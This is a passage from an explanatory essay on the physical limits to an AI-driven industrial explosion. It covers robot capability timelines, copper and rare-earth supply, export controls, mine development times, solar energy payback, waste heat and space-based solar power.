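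The figure of one task in 20 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share of tasks that people would still have to do. The 2026 tests suggest that it is far higher today. If robots could do only half of the necessary physical work, output could at most double before labour ran short again.

### When machines could build machines

Experts disagree about how soon robots will become capable enough. Brooks expects it to take more than ten years, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and developed GR00T, so Huang also has a commercial interest in the answer.

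To build machines without people, robots would have to mine, transport, assemble, inspect, repair and recover from their own mistakes. The plug, cloth and navigation results make this very unlikely within the next year or two. After that, the date depends mainly on whether controllers improve as quickly as AI has improved at unfamiliar computer games, which they might. In one difficult simulated benchmark, π0.5 completed 7 per cent of tasks alone and 26 per cent when Astra reviewed its movements before the robot made them. Adding training demonstrations raised the combination to 54 per cent, though it needed far more computing.

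Makers would then need time to produce enough robots. Bank of America's forecasts imply that shipments will almost double every year between 2026 and 2030. If that rate continued, annual production would pass 10 million in 2034. A sudden improvement in robot control could shorten the wait by attracting much more investment, since robots that could do most jobs would pay for themselves quickly.

The evidence therefore suggests that an industry that can reproduce itself without people is more likely in the 2030s than the 2020s, and it could take longer if robots need hands with a human sense of touch. Physical production could accelerate well before then, because the first few doublings of output do not require full automation. Until industry is fully automated, the people doing the remaining tasks could still halt the whole process by stopping work.

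## Do metals and minerals run short?

Robots that build more robots would need a growing supply of metal. That supply could fall short because there is too little ore of workable quality, because mines open too slowly, or because one country controls the refining. Only a lack of ore would be a lasting limit, but slow mine openings and export controls can hold up an industry for years even when plenty of metal remains in the ground.

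### Reserves, resources and ore grade

Most public figures on minerals come from the US Geological Survey (USGS), which compiles them from companies and governments. USGS (2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material that miners could extract profitably, now or potentially in the future. Reserves are the part that miners could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. Companies pay for drilling only as far ahead as their business requires, so reserves are a working inventory. When prices rise or methods improve, ore that was too poor to mine profitably becomes a reserve.

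The popular measure of "years of supply left" divides reserves by annual production, so it is a poor guide to how much metal is in the ground. In *Copper*, Flanagan (2026) puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and 2025 mine production at 23 million, which gives 43 years. But reserves in 1970 were only about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, and reserves are now 3.5 times as large.

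The measure can also be too optimistic because it assumes constant production. If copper production doubled every year from its 2025 level, miners would use up today's reserves in the sixth year. Geologists estimate that 5 billion tonnes remained in 2015, including undiscovered deposits. That is five times today's reserves, but it would run out in the eighth year.

The grade of an ore is the percentage of metal in it. Copper ore averaged roughly 2 per cent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 per cent now, so a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of ore instead of 50. In an appendix to his model of an automated economy, Binder assumes that mining effort is inversely proportional to grade, because halving the grade doubles the amount of rock miners must dig and crush. Smelting takes no more effort, because mines first concentrate the ore to about 30 per cent copper, whatever its grade.

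In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that this gradual rise in effort ends abruptly for scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc and gold. In good ore, the metal forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from crushed rock. In common rock, single metal atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, which a refinery would have to break down chemically to extract the metal. Skinner thought relatively little material fell between the two, so the energy needed per tonne of metal would jump by an estimated 100 to 1,000 times at what he called the mineralogical barrier. For copper, this barrier is probably near a grade of 0.1 per cent. Abundant metals such as iron and aluminium have no such barrier.

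### How far copper stretches

Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Doubling the economy's stock of equipment therefore takes about 800 million tonnes more. (It takes less if people have thrown much of the old copper away.) He reads the grades from a curve that shows how much copper deposits contain at each grade:

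| Size of economy | Total copper mined, past and future | Grade of the ore then being opened | Mining effort per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 billion tonnes | About 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 8 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The increase in effort varies widely among other metals. Binder estimates that nickel would take about 2.5 times the effort per tonne in an economy five times as large. Iron would take at most 1.4 times the effort even in an economy ten times as large, because the poorest iron ores in use are already about half as rich as the best.

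These increases barely affect his growth rate. With emergency working hours and before any resource costs, his automated economy grows at 0.79 a year. Scarcer metals reduce this by about 0.02, which lengthens the doubling time by little more than a week. Mining accounts for only about 4 per cent of the supply chain behind new investment, and most of mining's capital is in oil and gas wells. If metal mines hold 1 per cent of the capital that an automated economy needs, tripling the effort per tonne raises total capital by 2 per cent and slows growth by about 2 per cent. Steel also matters far more than copper to an economy that mostly builds machines and factories.

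This reasoning treats scarcity as an extra cost, which is reasonable while ore remains. At the 2025 London price of about $9,700 a tonne, a year's mined copper costs around $220 billion, or 0.2 per cent of world output. Producers could easily absorb a threefold increase. But if costs rose 100-fold at the mineralogical barrier, the same copper would cost about a fifth of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would bring that to almost twice world output.

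Binder says his extrapolation probably breaks down in an economy ten times the present size, where grades approach the barrier, but the USGS data suggest that it breaks down earlier. He puts identified copper resources at 2.1 billion tonnes, but Flanagan says that total includes 600 million tonnes already mined by 2015. Adding an estimated 3.5 billion tonnes of undiscovered copper brings the total to 5.6 billion tonnes. On Binder's assumptions, an economy seven times the present size would use all of it, and one five times the present size would require miners to find more than half of the undiscovered copper.

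A sevenfold expansion is almost three doublings. These would take a little over three years at Binder's emergency growth rate after delays, or about six years if households also consumed part of the output. Geologists may well find more copper, since their 1970 estimate of the world's identified and undiscovered copper was 1.6 billion tonnes, less than a third of the present estimate. But with yearly doubling, they would have very little time to look.

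### Magnets for robot motors

A humanoid needs small, light, strong motors, which usually contain permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. Magnets made for high temperatures also contain 2 to 4 per cent dysprosium.

Rare earths are relatively abundant in the Earth's crust. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, reports mine production of 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxide in 2025 and reserves more than 200 times as large. But rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so to get more dysprosium, miners have to dig up far more of the others than anyone wants to buy. Binder calls this the balance problem and estimates that each tonne of dysprosium could require mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of material, most of which producers would stockpile or throw away.

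The table assumes that each humanoid contains 3 kilograms of magnets with 3 per cent dysprosium, and the magnet results rise or fall in proportion to the 3 kilograms. For copper, it uses 8 kilograms per humanoid, the top of the 4 to 8 kilogram range in S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026).

| Material | One million humanoids | One billion humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 8,000 tonnes | 8 million tonnes |
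| Share of a year's mined copper | 0.03% | 35% |
| Magnets | 3,000 tonnes | 3 million tonnes |
| Dysprosium | 90 tonnes | 90,000 tonnes |
| Rare earths mined to obtain the dysprosium | 4,500–9,000 tonnes | 4.5–9 million tonnes |
| Compared with a year's rare-earth production | 1–2% | 12–23 times |

A million humanoids, slightly fewer than Bank of America expects makers to ship in 2030, would hardly affect the markets for rare earths and copper. A billion would require a much larger rare-earth industry but use only about 5 to 11 per cent of known rare-earth reserves. Copper would be a smaller problem. S&P Global calculates that reaching a billion humanoids by 2040 would mean making 205 million in that year, which would take 1.6 million tonnes of copper, or about 6 per cent of present demand.

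The cost of dysprosium would not stop robot makers either. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) gives an average price of $239 a kilogram for dysprosium oxide in 2025. At that price, the 90 grams of dysprosium in each of these robots would cost about $25. If the price rose fivefold, the dysprosium would cost about $125, less than 0.5% of the cost of a $30,000 robot.

Makers could also use less dysprosium. Light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several applications, and some robots may run cool enough to need little or no dysprosium. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy per unit of volume as neodymium magnets. Replacing 3 kilograms of neodymium magnets would take roughly 20 kilograms of ferrite, a third of the weight of a typical 60-kilogram humanoid. The extra weight would be a severe handicap for a robot that has to lift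 its own arms. Pumps and conveyor belts stay in one place, so they could use heavier ferrite motors, leaving more neodymium magnets for robots.

### Materials for chips and data centres

Computer chips consist mainly of silicon, one of the most common elements in Earth's crust, but making them also takes small amounts of much scarcer materials. Manufacturers melt the silicon for wafers in crucibles made of extremely pure quartz. Much of the best quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene stopped production in September 2024. Production resumed within weeks, so chipmakers could rely on their stocks, but a longer closure might have caused serious trouble.

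Chip factories use helium for cooling and to keep air away from wafers. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* reports that conflict in the Middle East disrupted helium production in Qatar, the largest exporter, and affected chipmaking. The helium was still in the ground, but customers could not get it.

Gallium is used in power electronics and some specialised chips, and germanium in high-performance optical fibre. Refineries recover both as by-products, gallium mainly while producing aluminium and zinc, and germanium while processing zinc ore and coal. According to the IEA, supplies of such metals therefore respond weakly to price. A higher germanium price will not lead a company to open a new zinc mine, since germanium contributes so little to the mine's income. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's gallium.

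Data centres use copper in much larger quantities than these minor metals. S&P Global estimates that a large AI training centre uses 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, or 47 in China, where operators install more backup equipment. It expects data centres to use 2.5 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040, up from 1.1 million in 2025. Even then, they would be only about 6 per cent of total copper demand.

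AI companies could also outbid most other buyers. In Binder's model, a server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000 and draw about 12 kilowatts, so a megawatt of servers costs around $35 million. The copper for that megawatt costs less than $400,000, or about 1 per cent. If copper became ten times as expensive, the data centre would cost about a tenth more. Copper makes up 10 to 15 per cent of the price of transformers and power cables, so a shortage would affect electricity grids long before it affected chip buyers.

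### Concentration and export controls

One country can interrupt the supply of a metal even if the metal is plentiful in the ground. China mines about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refines more than 90 per cent and makes almost 95 per cent of permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026). Its share of magnet production was about half two decades ago.

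In 2023 China banned exports of technology for processing and refining rare earths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. In April 2025 it began controlling exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. As a result, some carmakers outside China slowed or temporarily stopped production (IEA, 2026). In October China announced wider controls, which would also have covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths or technology. In November it suspended these wider controls for a year, but kept the April controls and began giving general licences to selected exporters.

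Trade later recovered, but the market remained divided. In spring 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. China restricts exports of 14 minerals to the United States, according to USGS (2026). Other governments have also imposed controls. The Democratic Republic of the Congo set quotas on cobalt exports, which helped raise the cobalt price by around 130 per cent.

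New mines alone would not end the dependence, because ore still needs refining. By 2035, existing and announced projects outside China could meet about half of the demand there for mined magnet rare earths, but only a quarter of the demand for refined material and less than a fifth of the demand for magnets. Refineries outside the dominant country cost 20 to more than 150 per cent more to build and about 50 per cent more to run. Some machines are also hard to buy. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for a key process that improves magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

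But the sums are small. The IEA estimates that diversifying rare-earth supply chains would cost about $60 billion over ten years, while fully enforced export controls could put $6.5 trillion of production outside China at risk each year. Stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost importing countries less than $900 million a year. Governments that expected an industrial explosion could easily afford both the new supply chains and the stockpiles, though money cannot immediately replace equipment and skilled workers.

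Export controls are therefore more likely to affect who industrialises first than whether anyone does. A Chinese robot maker can get the magnets locally, while an American or European competitor might have to wait years for them. By then, China could have a large lead.

### Can mines open fast enough?

Most forecasts of copper shortages are about the speed of mining rather than the amount of ore. The IEA expects supply from existing and planned mines to fall 25 per cent short of the world's needs in 2035, down from the 30 per cent it forecast a year earlier. S&P Global predicts a shortfall of 10 million tonnes by 2040, when it expects demand to reach 42 million. Mining companies helped pay for that research, and they benefit if governments believe copper is scarce. S&P Global also expects demand to grow by 14 million tonnes by 2040, twice the growth the IEA forecasts. Neither forecast includes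 an industrial explosion.

S&P Global says that identified but undeveloped copper typically takes 15 to 20 years to bring into production. For mines in general, one common breakdown is more than ten years from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Critics of fast-growth forecasts conclude that mines could not double their output every year.

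Defenders reply that a long construction time does not have to mean a long doubling time, because builders can start many mines at once. If a mine takes three years, they could open eight times as much capacity every three years. The table shows how much capacity has to be in development for each unit already working:

| Time to develop a mine | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every 2.2 years |
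|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 times | 1.6 times |
| 4.4 years | 20 times | 3 times |
| 15 years | 33,000 times | 110 times |

The reply works if developing a mine takes three years, because metal mines are a small part of the economy and investors could afford to build far more of them. It fails if development takes 15 years, so it depends on how much of the present delay is unavoidable. Permits and financing cause some of the delay, and companies often wait for better prices before they build. Robots could also save time by drilling and digging around the clock. But exploration proceeds in steps, because geologists need the results from one hole to decide where to drill the next.

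Supplying enough metal would be hardest at the beginning. Present mines add about 3 per cent a year to the copper already in use, so doubling that stock within a year would take 35 times their annual output. An automated sector would start much smaller. If it began with a hundredth of the copper in use, or 8 million tonnes, its first three doublings would take 8, 16 and 32 million tonnes. The third alone would take more than mines now produce in a year, even before counting other buyers. New mines would have to be ready by then, so somebody would have to start building them before the boom.

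Binder's fastest growth figures may understate this problem. Large mines often already run day and night with several crews, but he uses the 46 hours that an American miner works in an average week, which seems to imply that mines could run more than three times as long. His separate capacity figure suggests much less slack, since American mines already produce about 85 per cent of what they could.

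Exploration has also become less productive. S&P Global reports that companies discovered 120 million tonnes of copper in major deposits between 2010 and 2020, less than a third of what they found in the previous decade. The average ore grade at South American mines has fallen from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent since 2000. Companies have partly compensated by expanding old mines, which has added 400 million tonnes to reserves and resources since 2005, but that is only half of what it would take to double the world's copper once.

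### By-products and ordinary rock

Another objection is that miners cannot expand the supply of a by-product metal independently of the main metal they mine. Cobalt, for example, comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines. Copper mines recover about 12 tonnes of cobalt for every 1,000 tonnes of copper, so doubling their cobalt output might mean finding buyers for twice as much copper.

This problem is less serious when the whole economy grows, since the output of copper, zinc and aluminium would grow too. A shortage appears only if demand for the by-product rises faster, which could well happen with chips and robots because they start from a small base. Some refineries discard the minor metals in the ore they already process, so they could then recover more with new equipment and no new mines. But this works only if the refineries stay open, and many copper smelters outside China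 are struggling. In 2026 the benchmark fee that mines pay them for processing fell to zero.

A reader of Binder's series argued that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the world economy produces. A rough calculation for gold supports this. Average rock contains about 4 milligrams of gold per tonne, and mines produce around 3,300 tonnes of gold a year, so matching that output would take more than 800 billion tonnes of rock. That is about 100 times the 8 billion tonnes of critical-mineral ore mined in 2024, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). If digging, grinding and dissolving the rock cost $150 a tonne, the total would be about $120 trillion, slightly more than the world's annual output.

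But an automated economy would not need that much gold. Most gold goes into jewellery and investments, and electronics manufacturers use less than 300 tonnes a year. People already own more than 200,000 tonnes of gold. If manufacturers could buy it, their use could double more than nine times before they ran out.

### What could stretch the supply

Recycling would help a stable economy much more than a rapidly growing one. The IEA expects average recycling rates for important energy minerals to rise from about 10 per cent to almost 20 per cent by 2040, and says recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35 per cent by 2050. But if production doubled every year and machines lasted ten years, the machines scrapped each year would contain only about a thousandth of the metal needed for new ones, so recycling would supply little until growth slowed.

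Using metal more efficiently faces a similar difficulty. Replacing the copper cables between server racks with optical fibre could save 4 to 5 of the 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt that most data centres use, but this would offset only a small part of a single doubling.

The seabed could supply more metal. In the Pacific's Clarion-Clipperton Zone, lumps of ore called nodules lie on the sea floor 4 to 6 kilometres down. They contain an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel and 50 million of cobalt, more than all the reserves on land. Vehicles could collect them without drilling or blasting, though nobody had done so commercially by 2025, partly because the International Seabed Authority had not finished its rules. The nodules would add less to the copper supply. They contain 230 million tonnes of copper, which equals ten years of present mine production, or less than a third of what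 doubling the world's stock would take.

Substitution could relieve shortages the most, because it can replace a scarce metal with one that has no mineralogical barrier. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the crust and already carries electricity in most overhead power lines. An aluminium wire conducts 61 per cent as well as a copper wire of the same size, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to match a copper one, but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are roughly 1.3 times as large. Data centres and robots have little spare space, so they would probably keep using copper while buildings and grids switched to aluminium.

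Switching from copper to aluminium would reduce demand for copper ore but increase demand for electricity, since smelting a tonne of aluminium takes around 15 megawatt-hours. Replacing all the copper now mined each year with half its weight in aluminium would take about 170 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly half a per cent of the electricity the world generates.

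## Do energy and waste heat set the limit?

Most ways to deal with a metal shortage, such as switching to aluminium or mining poorer ores, take more energy. Energy could therefore limit growth even if metals did not, either because people cannot collect enough of it or because Earth cannot get rid of the waste heat.

### Five limits on exponential growth

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when growing energy demand would reach fixed physical limits. They start with the 633 exajoules a year that the world uses now, an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), and let demand grow at a constant continuous rate r. If a limit lies at N times present demand, demand reaches it after ln N / r years. Nachtrieb and Smith call the top of this fraction k, so t = k/r. They work out k for five limits, which gives these times:

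| Limit | What happens | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Demand equals all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 300 | 60 |
| Kelvin | Waste heat raises Earth's surface to 100 °C | 330 | 67 |
| Fuel | Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 680 | 147 |
| Dyson | Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 1,020 | 204 |
| Asimov | Reaching enough new stars would require travel faster than light | 1,340 | 237 |

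Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, holds more than 20 million times as much energy as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. But at these growth rates, the heat from fusion would boil the oceans long before the deuterium ran out. Fusion still grows until about 2200 in Nachtrieb and Smith's computer simulation because it models energy supply but not temperature.

The Kelvin limit also contains a simplification. A k of 10.0 is correct if Earth starts at 255 kelvin (K), or −18 °C, roughly its temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual surface average of about 288 K, with the greenhouse effect unchanged, lowers k to 9.3 and the time from 67 years to 62.

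### Could demand grow by 15 per cent a year?

World electricity use has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year. The 15 per cent is the growth rate of data centres' power demand over the past five years. Data centres used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, yet Nachtrieb and Smith's formulas apply the 15 per cent rate to all the world's energy use from the start.

This makes the limits look closer than they are. Data centres use roughly 1/400 of the world's energy, and growing at 15 per cent a year, they would take ln 400 / 0.15, or 40 years, to reach present world demand. If data centres alone kept growing at that rate, the Kelvin limit would be about 107 years away. The simulation, which separates AI from other demand, gives later dates than the formulas.

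To increase total energy use by 15 per cent in the first year, the world would have to add 3,000 gigawatts of average supply. The solar panels it installed in 2024 have a capacity of about 600 gigawatts, but they produce around 100 gigawatts on average, counting nights and cloudy days. An economy that relies on human workers could hardly increase its yearly solar installations thirtyfold within a few years.

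Data centres could keep growing at this pace for longer because they start from such low energy use. Casey Handmer, founder of Terraform Industries, which is developing ways to make fuel from electricity, told Patel in *China is killing the US on energy* that AI companies hardly care what power costs. Electricity accounts for only about a tenth of the cost of running a model. He thinks equipment is a more immediate limit, because customers have already reserved the gas turbines that manufacturers can make before about 2030. He expects solar power to supply most of the growth after that.

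Nachtrieb and Smith list other things that could slow AI's demand for energy: higher electricity prices, more efficient chips, a shift from training models to running them, and a shortage of human-written text to train on. All of these could take effect decades before waste heat mattered.

With full automation, however, 15 per cent would be slow. Binder's automated economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year with emergency working hours and construction delays, and its energy supply would have to grow about as fast. The assumed rate is therefore too low for an industrial explosion, although it is too high for an economy that depends on human labour.

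### Why the same sum supports both sides

The formula t = ln N / r also gives the time that energy use takes to grow by any factor N:

| Rise in energy use | 3% a year | 15% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 77 years | 15 years | 3.3 years |
| 100-fold | 154 years | 31 years | 6.6 years |
| 3,000-fold | 267 years | 53 years | 12 years |

A 3,000-fold rise would bring energy use to about a third of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. A sceptic can argue that an industry could not keep doubling every year, because it would reach that level in only 12 years. An advocate can reply that a 3,000-fold rise is already far more change than a singularity in the loose sense requires.

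Both are right. Because the formula contains a logarithm, raising the limit only slightly delays when industry reaches it. If industry doubles every year, a limit ten times as high takes only 3.3 years longer to reach, but it allows ten times as much industry before growth stops. A limit can therefore be high even if industry would reach it soon.

AI could grow by a larger factor than the whole economy before reaching energy limits. The amount of energy the world uses today could power 400 times the present data centres, even if chips became no more efficient. Planetary energy limits therefore cannot stop an explosion that runs on existing chips. They matter for an explosion that relies on factories, because the energy supply would have to keep growing.

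### Oil, gas and coal

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how far fossil fuels could support that growth. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and roughly a third of it, 500 billion, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist now. Doubling this capital stock would take another 500 billion barrels, plus 200 to 500 billion for transport and other uses during that period.

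About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. That is enough to double the capital stock, but increasing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels. On these figures, the oil would run out when the stock reached about two and a half to three times its present size.

Other fossil fuels would last longer. People have used only 16 per cent of the recoverable natural gas, so a fivefold expansion is possible and a tenfold one might be. Coal could support many more doublings, though miners would have to dig deeper. Binder expects climate damage to limit the burning of both fuels before they run out.

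An oil shortage would not necessarily stop growth. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that companies already turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel. Binder replied that his estimate described only today's production methods and that plenty of substitutes exist. Handmer's process would be another substitute if electricity were cheap enough.

Replacing fossil fuels with electricity would slow growth, though. Binder's automated economy grows at 0.79 a year on fossil fuels, before he counts the cost of depletion or construction delays. He recalculated this rate for grids that rely on a single other source:

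| Source of electricity | Growth rate with 2023 technology | Growth rate with projected 2035 technology |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, no batteries | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four hours of storage | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.51 |

At a growth rate of 0.37 a year, output doubles every 1.9 years. Even this is optimistic, because four hours of storage would not last through the night. A reader pointed this out, and Binder agreed.

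### How soon a power system can repay its energy

Building a solar panel takes energy. Its energy payback time, T, is how long it must run to produce that much. If all of its output went into building more panels, the fastest possible growth rate would be:

g = 1/T

A panel that took 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. A fleet of such panels could grow by at most a tenth each day, and at that rate it would double in about a week.

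Binder calculates that electricity generation in a solar-powered economy would have a payback time of about 1.6 years with today's methods. Even if everything except energy were free, growth would stay below 0.64 a year, and the economy would take at least 1.1 years to double. Electricity generation would then limit growth more tightly than any other industry he examined.

But most of the material in a modern panel is there to make it last decades outdoors, which matters little in a fast-growing industry. Binder therefore worked out a minimal system that has to last only a year. Its panels are plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. Iron–air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it as the iron rusts, supply power at night. Aluminium lines carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres.

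With current methods of making the materials, building the system takes 0.90 megajoules per watt of average supply. A watt is one joule per second, so the system takes 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to supply as much energy as was used to build it. The film accounts for about a sixth of that energy. Nearly two thirds goes into cables, converters and power lines, so the time would fall to 4.3 days if factories stood beside the panels and rise to 28 days if power had to travel 3,000 kilometres.

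The figure of 10.4 days leaves out the smelters, factories and vehicles that the system's builders would need. Faster growth makes these more expensive in energy terms, because the average machine is younger and has produced less. Binder allows for this with an extra term:

T = 10.4 + 154g

Here T is in days and g = 1/T is the growth rate per day. The equation becomes 154g² + 10.4g − 1 = 0, so g is about 0.054 and the doubling time is 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

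Transport delays could matter more than manufacturing time because most materials make two or three journeys between the mine and the finished system. A few days' delay on each journey adds up to more time than processing takes. Binder compared designs with and without storage and long power lines. Even with delays of up to 12 days per journey, the minimum doubling time for each design stayed between about ten days and a month.

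### What the minimal design leaves unproven

Nobody has built such a system. Its panels would use two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well in very thin films. Laboratory cells of this type have turned 28 per cent of sunlight into electricity, but manufacturers have not produced them on a large scale. The thin film would also have to survive a year of wind, rain and hail.

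The battery depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours (a year has 8,760). With a simpler catalyst, the battery would return about 50 per cent of the energy stored in it, down from about 55. The factory estimates are even less certain, because the AI model Claude estimated the factories' size and construction time. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the doubling time would rise to about a month, not counting any delays.

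Some elements would also run short. Supplying 100 TW, about five times present energy use, would take 9.1 million tonnes of iodine, compared with known reserves of 6.3 million, and 310,000 tonnes of caesium, compared with at most 190,000. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks perovskites without caesium should be possible. Tin would become scarce at around 1,000 TW, which would also take 90% of today's copper reserves. If each panel lasted only a year, operators would eventually have to recycle almost everything in the system every year.

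Land area sets a more definite limit. In a sunny place, the film would average about 40 watts per square metre. At that output, covering all the world's land would supply roughly 6,000 TW, 300 times present energy use, but would leave nowhere to live or grow food. Covering a twentieth would supply 300 TW, 15 times present use. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about four years.

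The payback calculation limits only how fast the energy supply can grow. In a version of Binder's model that leaves out equipment that exists only to serve human workers, free energy would speed up growth with present methods only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because industries such as steel and machine tools would hold it back. If the minimal design works, energy need not prevent yearly doubling, but this does not show that the whole economy could double in weeks.

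### What happens to the heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, balance the energy that each square metre of Earth receives and loses:

absorbed sunlight + waste heat = τσT⁴

T is now the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, and τ represents the greenhouse effect. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat supplied. If waste heat adds 1 per cent to absorbed sunlight:

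new temperature / old temperature = 1.01^(1/4) ≈ 1.0025

That is a rise of about 0.6 K from 255 K, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates to space. Balbi and Lingam apply the same ratio to the surface and get a rise of 0.7 K.

A given amount of waste heat would probably cause more warming than these figures suggest, because they leave out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. For 1.2 watts of waste heat per square metre, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a rise of 0.36 K, whereas climate simulations of the United States and western Europe gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

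One per cent of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1,200 TW over the planet. That is 60 times present energy use. Energy demand would reach that level in 136 years at 3 per cent annual growth, 27 years at 15 per cent, and 6 years if it doubled every year. Waste heat is negligible today, at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

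The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out, in response to Nachtrieb and Smith, that serious damage would begin long before the oceans boiled. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018), 12,000 TW would warm Earth by 7 K and 22,000 TW by 12 K. Those are about 600 and 1,100 times present energy use. A 3,000-fold rise in energy use would warm Earth by about 30 K, so an industry running on fusion power would have to leave Earth or stop growing before it reached that level.

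Waste heat is an old concern. Balbi and Lingam quote the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in the 1960s that heat from human activity could rival sunlight in less than two hundred years. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) warns of about 3 °C of warming from waste heat within a few hundred years. An industrial explosion would affect when the damage begins much more than how much energy use it takes to cause it.

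### Why solar power heats Earth less

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds to Earth's heat. Sunlight arrives whether anyone uses it or not. A solar panel adds heat only if it absorbs light that the ground beneath would have reflected:

extra heat = sunlight on the panel × (A − A_s)

A is the share of light that the ground reflects, and A_s is the share that the panel reflects. A panel that reflects 10 per cent of the light, standing on pale desert that reflects 30 per cent, adds heat equal to 20 per cent of the sunlight. If it turns 25 per cent of the sunlight into electricity, it adds 0.8 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A nuclear power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Solar power would add no extra heat on ground as dark as the panel.

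A solar-powered economy could therefore grow further than a fusion-powered one before overheating Earth, but it would need far more land. Growing either one 3,000-fold on Earth would cause extreme warming or require a sunlit area larger than all of Earth's land.

### Collecting energy in space

Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step if AI's demand keeps growing. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from such a move, but the advantages are real. Panels in space take up no land. According to *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (2026), a panel in an orbit with constant sunlight also produces about five times as much energy as the same panel on Earth.

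In most proposals, satellites turn sunlight into electricity and send it down as microwaves, which a ground station turns back into electricity. *Assess Space-Based Solar Power in European-Scale Power System Decarbonization* (2025) describes one design that would supply power for 99.7 per cent of the year.

Solar satellites that beam energy to Earth avoid nights and clouds, but not the waste-heat limit. Most of the sunlight they collect would otherwise have missed Earth, so beaming its energy down would warm the planet much as fusion does. At 1,200 TW, energy from space would cause the same 0.6 K of warming.

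The equipment would also be enormous. All beams spread with distance, and as *Space Solar Applications* (2026) notes, this requires large transmitters and receivers. The approximate rule is:

receiver width = 2.44 × wavelength × distance / transmitter width

The receiver has to be about 10.5 kilometres across if a transmitter 1 kilometre across sends microwaves with a 12-centimetre wavelength from 36,000 kilometres up. A satellite at this height stays above the same point on Earth, so it can serve one receiver continuously.

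Lower satellites can use smaller transmitters, but they keep moving out of range and into Earth's shadow. *Constellation-Level Power Allocation for LEO Space-Based Solar Power* (2026) reports a simulation in which a constellation in low orbit delivered at most 2 megawatts, enough for about 165 of the servers in Binder's model. Each ground station that received power averaged only 40 to 75 kilowatts.

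Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system that delivers useful power from a satellite to the ground, and *Wireless Energy Transfer for Space Applications* (2026) identifies that as the next milestone. The need to space satellites apart in orbit and to find receiver sites that people will accept would also limit the number of satellites.

Using the energy in space would avoid the beam and the heat on Earth, which is one reason companies are interested in putting computers in orbit. Industry could in principle spread from there into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors around the Sun. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that some arrangements of orbiting reflectors would be stable without active control. Collisions would still be a danger, though stacking the orbits in parallel planes could reduce it. A complete swarm would need so many collectors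 that debris from one collision might set off a cascade of others, a possibility that *Ground to Dust* (2025) examines.

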